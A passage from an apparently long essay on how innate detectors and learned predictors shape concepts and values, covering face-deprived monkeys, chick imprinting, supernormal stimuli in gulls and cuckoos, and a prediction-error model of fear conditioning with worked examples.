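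Conlern requires the midbrain to influence the cortex, and some evidence suggests that it does. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, silenced the colliculus and found that neurons in a face area of the temporal cortex became less selective, mainly between 70 and 140 milliseconds after an image appeared. This is a moment-to-moment effect on the adult cortex. Krauzlis suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024) that the circuit may also drive the cortex's development, but the recordings do not test this.

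The same three researchers have since looked for responses to emotion. *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that expressions affected 10–15% of colliculus neurons at about 50 milliseconds, and that most of these neurons responded best to threat or fear. Their September preprint, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (2026), describes two largely separate groups of neurons, one with a fast preference for threat and one with a slower preference for fear. An innate detector for a frightened face would be a better starting point for concern about a friend than a detector for faces in general. However, these responses may not be innate. An adult monkey has had many chances to learn what follows a threatening look, and the slower response to fear leaves more time for the cortex to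 contribute.

### Growing up without faces

If Conspec is innate and Conlern depends on experience, an animal that has never seen a face should still prefer faces but lack the cortical specialization for them. In macaques, that specialization consists of face patches, small areas of the temporal cortex that respond much more to faces than to other things. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned monkeys from the age of one month and found that the patches emerge over the first year (*Development of the macaque face-patch system*, 2017).

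In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he first tested them with photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces apart. He then let them see either human or monkey faces for a month. They became selective for the species they had seen and had great difficulty regaining the ability to distinguish faces of the other. These results closely match what Morton and Johnson's theory predicts.

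Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) obtained a different result in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. According to the New Statesman, they raised three macaques whose human carers wore welder's masks. The monkeys could hear and smell others in the colony but not see them. After a year, brain scans showed no face patches. The later review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places, and that face areas remained weak even after the monkeys began to see faces. Arcaro and colleagues also found that, unlike normally reared monkeys, these monkeys did not look preferentially at faces.

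The two studies are compatible on the cortex, because Sugita tested behavior, and face patches should be missing if Conlern had no faces to learn from. His monkeys could also have distinguished faces without innate knowledge of them. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the training data of an image-recognition network, and the network could still tell faces apart without a significant deficit. General experience with objects may have been enough for the monkeys too.

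The two studies' results conflict on where the monkeys looked. Sugita's monkeys kept their preference for faces for up to two years, which counts against the idea that an early bias faded in Arcaro's monkeys because nothing sustained it, as newborn tracking fades in humans. Competition from hands may be a better explanation. Arcaro's monkeys had spent a year watching hands bring them food and toys, and hands had become what interested them most. A weak innate bias could make a face more attractive than an unfamiliar object but not more attractive than a hand. Showing both groups the same pictures, with and without hands, would test this. One of the studies had only three monkeys, so individual differences could also explain part of the disagreement.

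Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate. In a later review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019), Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue that face areas develop by the same rules as the rest of the cortex. On their account, the visual system has a map of the visual field from birth, and an animal looks directly at whatever matters to it. Faces therefore often appear at the center of the visual field, and the part of the temporal cortex connected to the center of the map comes to specialize in them. This would explain, without assuming any innate knowledge of faces, why face areas appear in similar places in different monkeys.

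This account has difficulty explaining results from people born blind, who have never looked directly at anything. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned congenitally blind people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Faces produced the strongest response in roughly the area where sighted people have a face region. The researchers suggested that long-range connections with other parts of the brain determine the region's position. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports a similar result with schematic faces converted into sound. Every early-blind participant showed more activity for faces than for houses in the left face region.

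Unlike the monkeys behind the room dividers, blind people have had years of contact with others by voice and touch. Genes may therefore determine roughly where a face area will form, while some kind of experience with faces or social partners is needed to form it. This fits the weaker version of Turner's premise about where concepts form.

### How a chick comes to follow one hen

Chick imprinting goes further than the newborn's preference because it connects an innate reaction to an individual the chick has learned to recognize. Soon after hatching, a chick learns what a conspicuous nearby object looks like and then follows it. The object is normally the mother, but in a laboratory it can be a red box.

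Chicks prefer some objects to others. In one experiment that Rosa Salva and colleagues summarize, some chicks imprinted on a red box and others on a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic hen. A day later, both groups preferred to approach the fowl. Chicks that had imprinted on the box could switch to the fowl after further exposure, but chicks that had started with the fowl did not switch to the box. The preference for the fowl emerges even without an example to learn from, two to five hours after general stimulation such as running about, handling or the sound of a hen's calls.

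Damage to various parts of the forebrain impairs a chick's learning about a particular object, but as of 2011 no such damage had removed the innate preference. The detector therefore seems to influence which object the chick learns about, while separate circuits store what the object looks like. The genes do not have to encode the mother's appearance, because the first animal's head a chick sees usually belongs to her or to a sibling.

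Sgadò and colleagues report a recent finding that complicates this division. In chicks that had never seen a face, some neurons responded more strongly to face-like patterns than to other patterns. These neurons are in a forebrain region that biologists often compare to the prefrontal cortex of mammals. They may only be receiving the output of a detector elsewhere. If they aren't, part of the chick's learning system has some innate content.

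### Training a complex concept with a simple cue

In imprinting, the cue closely resembles the concept, because the detector responds to heads and the chick learns a particular animal with a head. But a cue can train a concept that it hardly resembles. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, demonstrated this with a program that learned to find hands in ordinary video without labels. Hands are hard to learn from patterns alone because they take many shapes and occupy little of the scene.

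The program began with a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving region touches a stationary one and the stationary one then moves or changes. Young infants notice such events, and the region that moves first is usually a hand. The program collected images of these regions and learned what they looked like. It also learned to use the surrounding body to predict where a hand was likely to be, so it could find hands in unfamiliar positions and use them as new examples.

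A simplified version shows why the learned detector goes beyond the cue. Let $x_t$ be a still image of a small region, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the innate detector marks that region as a mover and 0 if it does not. Let $h(x_t)$ be the output of the learned detector. Training reduces

$$L_1 = \sum_t \left(h(x_t) - m_t\right)^2$$

The learned detector receives no information about movement, so at best it can estimate from a region's appearance how likely the region is to be a mover. That probability is much higher for a hand than for wallpaper, so after training the detector's output is relatively high even for a hand lying still on a table, which the innate detector does not respond to.

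Ullman and colleagues used the same events to teach the program where people are looking. A person who reaches for a cup usually looks at it, so the direction from the face to the point of contact provides a label for the image of the face. If $f_t$ is that image, $u_t$ the direction and $g$ the learned estimate of gaze, training reduces

$$L_2 = \sum_t \lVert g(f_t) - u_t \rVert^2$$

The program could then estimate gaze from a face when no hand was moving. The original cue is defined without reference to eyes or looking.

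Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) generalize this idea in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*. They propose that the brain has many cost functions (quantities that learning reduces, such as $L_1$ or $L_2$), which differ between regions and change during development. Genes can specify only fairly simple cost functions, but what an animal learns from these can supply the signals for more complex ones, a process they call bootstrapping. An infant might use a crude face detector to learn about faces, then use faces to learn about gaze, and use gaze to learn which object a parent is talking about.

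Bootstrapping also removes part of the grounding problem, because a fixed circuit can train a set of neurons whose location the genes specify, so the output comes from a known place whatever the rest of the cortex has learned. However, errors can pass from one stage to the next. If doors and pets moved objects as often as hands do, the program would learn a muddled concept of a hand and estimate gaze less accurately. The method also fails if the animal never sees the examples, as with the monkeys whose carers wore masks.

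To train a detector for a friend's distress, the starting cue would have to accompany real distress often enough. A cry or a frightened face might work, and some neurons in the superior colliculus may already respond to frightened faces. The woman who hears about Anna's broken leg has neither cue, so the training would have to produce a detector that also responds to a calmly spoken sentence.

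## What exaggerated and counterfeit stimuli reveal about innate detectors

Fake stimuli can reveal which features a detector responds to. If an animal responds to a crude model as strongly as to the real thing, its response must depend on features that the two share. If it responds more strongly to the model, the circuit probably detects a cue that normally accompanies the real thing rather than the real thing itself. A *supernormal stimulus* is an altered or artificial stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one. One example may be a scrambled, top-heavy photograph that newborns prefer to a real face.

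### The gull chick and the red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch on the lower half. The chick pecks at the patch, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported an experiment in which they showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads. The most effective model hardly resembled a gull. It was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip (Ross-Smith, 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*).

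Later experiments help to explain how this can happen. When researchers separated the features of a model head, they found that the chicks' responses to the separate features roughly added up to their response to the whole. In its simplest form the rule would be

$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $R$ is the rate of pecking, $x_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ (such as redness, thinness or movement) and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. Nothing in this rule reduces the response to an object that is too red or too thin to be a beak, so a rod can score higher than any parent. The rule must have limits, however. Ross-Smith found that medium and large red spots worked equally well, while small or blurred ones worked less well.

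Tinbergen's other famous result is that chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colors, but in the data he published in 1948, they pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others. According to a *Nature* news report reproduced on the blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he then compared red and black shown equally often, found that chicks preferred red, and used the result to correct the original figures. He explained the correction at first, but left it out of his books of 1951 and 1953.

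ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. Red again failed to come first when they showed it more often than the rest. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. The chicks had lost interest in the red model through seeing too much of it. Tinbergen's guess was therefore right, although he had never run the full experiment that would have supported it. The replication also shows how quickly experience can alter an apparently simple response, even during a test.

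It is less clear what the rod shows about how chicks detect a parent. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees the beak from below, so the beak looks narrow and its patch looks stretched. Ross-Smith tested this on 31 lesser black-backed gull chicks from an incubator, aged about 4 to 41 hours. She compared the rod with two card models of a head, one in profile and one seen from below, and found little support for the idea. The idea also doesn't explain the white rings, or why chicks of species without a red patch respond supernormally too.

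Ross-Smith found somewhat more support for a connection with food. Worms, insect larvae and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped, and her chicks tended to choose food items with these features. She also cites a 1981 study in which gull chicks peeped at realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If the chicks take the rod for food, it isn't acting as an exaggerated parent. Counting pecks is not enough to tell whether one detector is overexcited or two different detectors both produce pecking. She also could not rule out that the preference is an accidental by-product of the chick's nervous system.

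### The cuckoo's call

A common cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest and throws out the host's eggs or young. The hosts then bring this one chick as much food as they would a whole brood. Biologists often supposed that its bright red mouth was a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues tested this in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)* (1999) by reddening the mouths of nestlings in three host species, robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. The parents gave these nestlings no more food than the others.

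The cuckoo chick's call, rather than its size, explains its success, because the call sounds like a whole brood. *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls* (Davies, Kilner and Noble, 1998) found that reed warblers did not bring enough food to a single blackbird or song thrush chick, although these are also much larger than a warbler chick. Parents brought more food to an ordinary brood when they heard recordings of a cuckoo or of several warbler chicks, but not when they heard recordings of one warbler chick.

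The call works because the parents combine two kinds of evidence. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) showed that reed warblers adjust their feeding to both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear, which together indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either alone. A lone cuckoo has only one mouth to display, so it compensates by calling more. In the sum above, a high value for sound offsets a low value for sight. The cuckoo's call is better described as a counterfeit than as an exaggeration, because the total response only reaches the level that a normal brood would produce.

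A counterfeit is weaker evidence about a detector than an exaggeration, because a good enough copy can deceive an animal that has the right concept. A mother may run to a recording of her baby crying even though she has a concept of her baby. The warblers' mistake is more informative because they keep feeding a single enormous chick even though it looks nothing like their own. Whatever else they know about the chick does not stop them from feeding it.

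### Babies' faces

Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain infant features, including a round face, a high forehead, big eyes and a small nose and mouth, make people want to look after a baby. He called these features the *baby schema*. *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) started with photographs of 17 infants and used morphing software to make a more babyish and a less babyish version of each face. Sixteen women without children then looked at all 51 pictures in a brain scanner and rated how cute each face was.

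The women rated the more babyish versions cutest and the less babyish ones least cute. The more babyish faces also produced the strongest activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in anticipating reward. Activity there did not differ significantly between the untouched and the less babyish faces. Since the same infants appeared in all three versions, the changes in response came from the altered features rather than from differences between individual babies.

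But this isn't quite a supernormal response, because the faces were more babyish than the originals but still within the range of real babies. Glocker and colleagues kept every measurement within two standard deviations of the average for real infants so that the faces would look normal. The scan doesn't identify an innate detector either. The striatum is one of the regions that Byrnes assigns to learning, and its activity in this experiment rose and fell with that of a face-processing area of the cortex. Glocker and colleagues say they cannot separate the contribution of evolution from that of culture. All the women had looked after children or grown up with a younger sibling, and presumably all had seen plenty of dolls and cartoons.

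### Exaggeration of learned preferences

Training can also give animals a preference for exaggerated stimuli. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking at a disc 60 millimeters wide and nothing for pecking at one 50 millimeters wide. When it later sees discs of many sizes, it may peck most at one larger than 60 millimeters. Psychologists call this *peak shift*, and Ross-Smith traces it to a 1959 paper by Hanson.

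A common explanation is that reward creates a tendency to respond, which spreads to similar sizes, while the lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way. The bird's response to a disc of width $x$ is the difference between them. If both spread by about 10 millimeters and holding back is half as strong, then

$$N(x) = e^{-(x-60)^2/200} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(x-50)^2/200}$$

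$N$ is about 0.70 at 60 millimeters and peaks at about 0.74 near 63 millimeters, a size for which the bird has never received food. The 63-millimeter disc is slightly less like the rewarded disc, which lowers $N$, but it is also further from the unrewarded one, which raises $N$ by more.

Some researchers consider peak shift and supernormal responses essentially the same, because in both cases an animal extends a response to a stimulus it has not met before. If they are right, a strong response to an exaggerated model is evidence of how detectors generalize, but tells us very little about whether they are innate or learned.

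Recordings from the visual cortex support this view. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the firing of monkey neurons to evolve images. An image-generating network turned 40 random codes into pictures. The researchers showed these to a monkey and ranked the codes by how strongly a neuron, or a small group of neurons, responded. They kept the ten best codes and made 30 new ones by mixing and altering the old ones. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

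The researchers ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area that includes face patches. The strongest responses to artificial and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and in 24 of those the artificial image produced the stronger response. Many of these artificial images did not show recognizable objects.

At least some of these neurons had learned their preferences, because a few sites produced images resembling laboratory staff in face masks, which monkeys could not have been born recognizing. At one of these sites, though, photographs of a familiar animal carer still worked slightly better than the artificial images, so it doesn't clearly show that an exaggerated image can outdo the real thing a neuron has learned to prefer. An artificial network gives clearer evidence. Ponce and colleagues applied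 the same method to an image-recognition network whose detectors all came from training, and the resulting images usually activated a unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. For the "honeycomb" unit, the artificial image was about 1.4 times as effective as the best photograph. Something similar happens when engineers optimize a language model too hard against a learned reward model.

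A single neuron is also a poor proxy for a concept. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. So an image that excites one neuron unnaturally strongly need not look to the monkey like an especially good example of anything.

### Evidence that a detector is innate

Peak shift requires a history of reward and non-reward, so the best test uses animals without that history. Chicks hatched in an incubator have never seen a parent or received food from one. Ross-Smith found that such chicks peck at a wide range of objects and then adjust quickly with experience, which suggests that the innate part of the response is broad. The chicks that preferred a face after hatching in the dark also showed their preference without a history of reward and non-reward.

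Young animals that respond to a cue their parents lack provide another kind of evidence. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* describes a 1962 experiment in which Hailman showed cardboard heads to chicks taken from nests. Adult laughing gulls have no patch on the beak, yet their chicks pecked at the red patch on a model of an American herring gull. The chicks could not have learned about the patch from their parents, but they might have learned to peck at red, because adult laughing gulls have dark red beaks in the breeding season. Testing chicks hatched in an incubator, which have never seen an adult's beak, would settle the point.

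By this standard, the gulls provide good evidence of an innate detector, while the warblers and the women do not. Adult warblers might learn that noisy nests need more food. Glocker and colleagues cite evidence that infants respond to the baby schema at four months, but by that age they have seen many faces. *Pet Face*, a review of how people respond to animals and infants, states that adults' automatic reactions to infants do not depend on culture or on experience caring for children. This makes an innate contribution more likely, but researchers have no adults to test who have never seen a baby.

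### Whether later knowledge corrects the error

Gull chicks seem to outgrow their mistake, at least partly. Ross-Smith found that as wild-reared chicks got heavier, flat card models appealed to them less and realistic heads appealed to them more. She used weight as a stand-in for age, so maturing eyesight may have contributed, but she thinks the chicks were probably also learning what their parents looked like.

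Reed warblers, which are cuckoo hosts, throw out some cuckoo eggs but will feed a cuckoo chick until it leaves. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999), hosts evolved egg rejection in response to cuckoos. Biologists think that individuals in some host species also learn what their own eggs look like and reject any that differ.

Learning might make this second error worse. A cuckoo egg usually lies among the host's own eggs, so a bird that learns from its first clutch mostly learns the right appearance. But the cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest, so a first-time parent that learned from it would learn the wrong appearance and might reject its own young in later years. Learning can correct an innate response only if the animal gets reliable examples.

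In people, knowledge seems to change actions more than feelings. Glocker and colleagues point out that the response to baby features extends to adults, animals and objects, and they suggest that it may help explain the appeal of the teddy bear and the Volkswagen Beetle. Knowing that a teddy bear is not a baby stops an adult from trying to feed it but does not make it less endearing. This everyday observation fits the idea that the cue produces a feeling directly and the world model helps decide what to do about it.

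Nobody has measured how much of what adults value rests on cues of this kind, but an experimenter can test one value at a time by changing the cue while a person's beliefs stay the same, or the reverse. Glocker and colleagues changed the cue, and the women's reward response changed with it, so at least part of the appeal of babies depends on their features. By contrast, the distress of the woman on the telephone depended mostly on her beliefs, and most of it would disappear if the caller rang back to say that a different Anna had broken her leg. Concern for absent friends, loyalty to a country and hopes for one's grandchildren resemble her case more than the teddy bear's, because they usually operate with no suitable cue present. Cues may still have helped to form these values during childhood.

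Feelings can persist despite contrary knowledge even when no sensory cue triggers them. A reader can cry over a character's death in a novel while knowing that the character never existed. The page contains no face or voice for an innate detector to respond to, so the tears must depend on learned concepts.

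## How a learned predictor carries an innate reaction over to a concept

A large spider running across the floor makes many people jump, and the sentence "there's a spider behind you" can have much the same effect. An innate detector could produce the first reaction, because a dark, scuttling shape is a simple visual pattern, but the second requires knowledge of English and of spiders. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains the second reaction with what he calls a short-term predictor, a circuit that learns to predict an innate reaction from activity in the world model.

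### Inputs, output and teaching signal

The predictor receives a large, mixed sample of activity from the world model, most of it irrelevant. It sends a single signal to one innate circuit, such as the one that raises physiological arousal (a faster heartbeat, sweating palms, wider pupils). That circuit sends back a teaching signal that indicates how strong the reaction actually was.

Genes have to specify only where the predictor's output goes and where its teaching signal comes from. Learning determines which input stands for spiders. If some pattern in the cortex is regularly active just before arousal rises, the connections from that pattern to the predictor grow stronger. Byrnes compares one version of the circuit to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in the activity of an artificial network.

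Unlike the fixed circuit that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark shape, a predictor has to learn from a few painful mistakes, but it can learn cues that no ancestor encountered. If a shout of "Fore!" on a golf course often precedes a blow to the face, a person soon flinches at the shout. Byrnes thinks the brain uses both kinds of circuit.

Let $x_i$ be the activity of input $i$ and $w_i$ the strength, or weight, of its connection. The prediction is

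$$P = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

When the teaching signal $T$ arrives, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(T - P)\,x_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. An input that was silent keeps its old weight, and all the active inputs share the same error, $T - P$. The error gives the predictor more information than a reward would, because it indicates which way the output was wrong and by how much.

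This is almost the same as the model of conditioning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. They wrote

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\beta\left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

where $V_i$ is the strength of the association between cue $i$ and an outcome, such as a shock, and $\lambda$ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. The sum covers all the cues present. The rate $\alpha_i$ depends on how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ depends on the outcome. If every input is either on or off, the two rules differ only in their learning rates. Both resemble the rule for learned value, but here the circuit predicts one bodily reaction instead of total future reward. Byrnes suggests that the brain has dozens to hundreds of such predictors, for reactions such as goosebumps, freezing and the release of the stress hormone cortisol.

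### A spider in the cellar

Suppose a boy meets a spider three times in the same corner of a cellar, then once each in a bathroom, a shed, a tent and a garage. He then returns to the cellar corner four times and finds no spider. An innate detector responds fully to each spider, so $T = 1$ at each encounter. Each place is a separate input, all the weights start at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.25.

| Event | Prediction | Teaching signal | Spider weight afterwards | Corner weight afterwards |
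|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in corner, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spider in corner, second time | 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Spider in corner, third time | 0.75 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Spider in bathroom | 0.44 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Spider in shed | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Spider in tent | 0.68 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Spider in garage | 0.76 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Corner without spider, four visits | 0.44, falling to 0.18 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

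After the first three meetings, the predictor cannot distinguish the spider from the corner, because the two have always appeared together. Meetings in other places separate them, since the spider is present every time and keeps gaining weight, while the bathroom gains only 0.14 and the garage 0.06. The corner keeps its weight until the boy goes back there and nothing happens.

The order of events matters because the inputs share one error. Suppose the boy had first met a spider in the corner after the spider's weight had reached 0.82. The error would have been only 0.18, and the corner would have gained about 0.04 instead of 0.25. Psychologists call this blocking, because what an animal has already learned about one cue blocks learning about another.

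### How a prediction sets off the reaction

So far the predictor only forecasts arousal. In Byrnes's account, its output can also cause arousal. If the innate circuit has clear evidence of its own, such as a spider in view, it uses that evidence and overrides the predictor. Otherwise it produces whatever reaction the predictor indicates, an arrangement he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". With $R$ for the reaction,

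$$R = \begin{cases} T & \text{if the innate circuit has evidence of its own} \\ P & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and $R$ is what returns to the predictor as its teaching signal.

This is why a warning can frighten the boy. The words activate the same concept of a spider as the sight of one, and that concept now has a weight of 0.82, so his arousal rises to 0.82 with no spider in view. He doesn't need to have heard the word while looking at a spider, as long as his cortex had already linked the word to the concept.

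In this mode, the teaching signal equals the prediction, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. As a result, talking about spiders doesn't reduce the fear of them.

### Extinction

Psychologists call the decline of a learned reaction when the expected outcome stops coming *extinction*. In the last row of the table, which shows an example, we assumed a teaching signal of 0. But if the corner frightens the boy and the innate circuit defers to the predictor, the teaching signal will match his fear, and he will never learn that the corner is safe. For extinction to happen, some innate circuit has to end the reaction.

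Byrnes finds a possible example in a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder while his drama teacher waited below. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually cut off the fear reaction as wasteful because nothing was happening. The cutoff produced an error that the predictor learned from while Burns was still on the ladder. Byrnes would be less confident of a lasting cure if Burns had climbed down the moment he felt calm. He believes this explanation but admits that it resembles "speculation piled on top of speculation".

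The simple rule also makes extinction too thorough. In animals, an extinguished fear often returns after a delay or in a new place, which should not happen if the original weight were gone. Many researchers therefore think extinction mostly adds new learning that suppresses the old. Byrnes allows for both erasure and suppression.

The same reasoning applies to concern for a friend. If a predictor produces part of the woman's bad feeling about Anna's leg, the unpleasantness of the feeling doesn't weaken the predictor's response, because its weights change with prediction error, not reward. The next piece of bad news will affect her just as much unless an innate circuit overrides the prediction.

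### Attention and learning rate as gates

Because every active input shares the error, the rule could produce absurd fears. If a man is daydreaming about the singer Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his view, the rule would connect the thought of Taylor Swift to alarm.

Byrnes proposes that innate circuits prevent this in two ways. First, the spider detector triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the man's eyes and head and forces his attention onto what he sees, ending the daydream. Second, this predictor's learning rate is zero unless he is attending to visual input. Imagining a spider can still make him nervous, but it does not change the predictor's weights.

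This works only if the predictor does most of its learning after attention has shifted to the spider. The daydream was active just before the first jolt of alarm, so a predictor that learned only from that moment would link the alarm to the daydream. Most of the learning could happen after the shift, because the reaction to a spider usually lasts for seconds and attention can shift within a fraction of a second. Byrnes relies on such brief shifts and argues that people rarely notice them. He suggests that the chemical acetylcholine may help control attention and perhaps the learning rate, but says he doesn't know the details.

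In a May 2026 revision, Byrnes applies the idea to interoception. Someone reading about a furious hero may have the concept of rage active in her cortex while her body is only mildly angry, or not angry at all. A predictor that learned at that moment would associate the concept of rage with a calm body. Byrnes therefore suggests that some predictors learn only while a person attends to her bodily state. He also uses these predictors to explain how the brain registers another person's feelings.

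One critic objected that these gates are not selective enough. If a spider lands on one of two people exploring a dark basement, the other will look at his companion as well as the spider, but he won't become afraid of his companion. Similarly, a spider on an old exercise bike wouldn't make him afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first replied that attention moves perhaps ten times a second and would rest mostly on the spider. The critic pointed out that it would also rest on whatever the spider had landed on, and Byrnes conceded this.

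His second reply was that people probably do learn some fear of the bike, but too little to notice. The predictor treats that bike, that basement and that lighting as separate weak signs of danger. Together they might make a person uneasy, but a different bike in a bright gym would have almost no effect. Finding spiders on five bikes in five places would make the fear noticeable, and many uneventful encounters with bikes would remove it.

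Blocking is another answer to the objection, though Byrnes doesn't use it. An adult who already fears spiders has a high prediction as soon as he recognizes one, so little error remains to strengthen the link between the bike and fear. With the numbers above, that link would gain about 0.04. The objection is stronger for a young child seeing her first spider, because the error is largest then. Byrnes says only that his account matches his own experience. A better test would be to measure how much people sweat when they see an object that a spider once landed on.

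### When concepts shift

A predictor can also go wrong because the world model changes. Suppose the concept of a spider is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the predictor's weights match that pattern. If the pattern later rotates by an angle $\theta$ while keeping the same overall strength, a predictor with fixed weights gives

$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}}\cos\theta$$

A 60-degree rotation halves the reaction, and a 90-degree rotation eliminates it. The old weights may also respond to another concept that now uses the same neurons. A predictor that is still learning can adjust, because each encounter with a real spider provides a new teaching signal.

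Such changes occur in at least one part of the brain. Schoonover and colleagues reported in 2021 that neurons in a smell area of the mouse cortex changed their responses over days and weeks. A classifier trained on the first day's recordings could barely distinguish the smells after 32 days. Pairing a smell with shocks did not stabilize the responses, though daily exposure to a smell slowed the change. Areas that hold more abstract concepts may behave differently. Byrnes points out that adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, and infers that the links between concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. But those links could also last because the linked concepts keep adjusting to each other.

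Imprinting is a harder case, because Byrnes supposes that a gosling's predictor for "mother" learns only between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. One of his readers objected that the predictor would miss much of what the gosling later learns about its mother, and would become less accurate as the gosling's concepts changed. One remedy would be for the predictor to train on its own output. If it were 95% sure that an animal was the mother, it would train as if that were certain. Byrnes thinks this might work but might also make the predictor respond to meaningless patterns, because no independent signal would correct its mistakes. He suggests the predictor may simply shut down as the goose grows up and other mechanisms take over.

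A lasting concern for other people would have the same problem. The predictor would stay accurate only if the relevant concepts stayed stable or innate cues, such as cries and faces, recurred often enough.

### Evidence from rats and mice

The best evidence for learned predictors comes from fear conditioning. A rat hears a tone and then receives a mild shock to its feet, and after a few pairings it freezes at the tone alone. *A role for midline and intralaminar thalamus in the associative blocking* explains that neurons in the basolateral amygdala are critical for learning this association and receive signals about both the tone and the shock from the cortex and thalamus (a relay in the middle of the brain). They connect to the central amygdala, which sends signals on to the brainstem. A predictor needs roughly this layout. In *Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala*, Sun, Gooch and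 Sah (2020) say there is strong evidence that changing connections in the basolateral amygdala underlie fear learning, but that no mechanism yet explains it fully.

The teaching signal seems to come at least partly from the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that organizes freezing and escape. In *Neural substrates for expectation-modulated fear learning in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray*, Johansen, Tarpley and colleagues (2010) found that inactivating this region with a drug weakened the amygdala's response to shocks and impaired learning. In *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*, Kincheski, Mota-Ortiz and colleagues (2012) produced fear of a smell by injecting a stimulating chemical into the dorsolateral part of the region in place of a painful event.

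Yeh, Ozawa and Johansen (2021) tested the teaching signal more precisely in *Functional organization of the midbrain periaqueductal gray for regulating aversive memory formation*. They gave rats three pairings of a tone with a one-second shock and used light to silence neurons in the periaqueductal gray for about a second and a half around each shock. Silencing dorsolateral neurons this way made rats freeze less at the tone the next day than control rats did. Silencing the same neurons about a minute after each shock did not reduce freezing, and neither did silencing ventrolateral neurons during the shock.

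The researchers then silenced only the dorsolateral neurons that connect to one part of the thalamus. This also weakened learning, but silencing them during the tone did not reduce fear the rats had already learned. The model predicts this result because a predictor needs a teaching signal to learn but not to produce its output. The route from these neurons to the amygdala remains uncertain because they also branch to other regions.

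There is also evidence for the subtraction in the learning rule. Johansen and colleagues found that both the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray respond less to a shock that the rat expects. According to Yeh and colleagues, a well-trained tone activates a pathway from the central amygdala to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray, which damps the brain's response to the coming shock and so limits further learning. In the rule's terms, the prediction reduces the error. They also review other experiments in which inhibiting the ventrolateral neurons strengthened fear learning.

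Byrnes thinks the teaching signal ultimately reaches many predictors as dopamine. *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. In male mice, dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum carried a prediction error during fear learning. Inhibiting their endings there impaired learning, and exciting them enhanced it. The mice no longer needed these neurons once they had formed the memory. However, Byrnes places most of his predictors for bodily reactions in parts of the amygdala, the septum and another part of the striatum, and he has suggested that dopamine in the tail has a different function.

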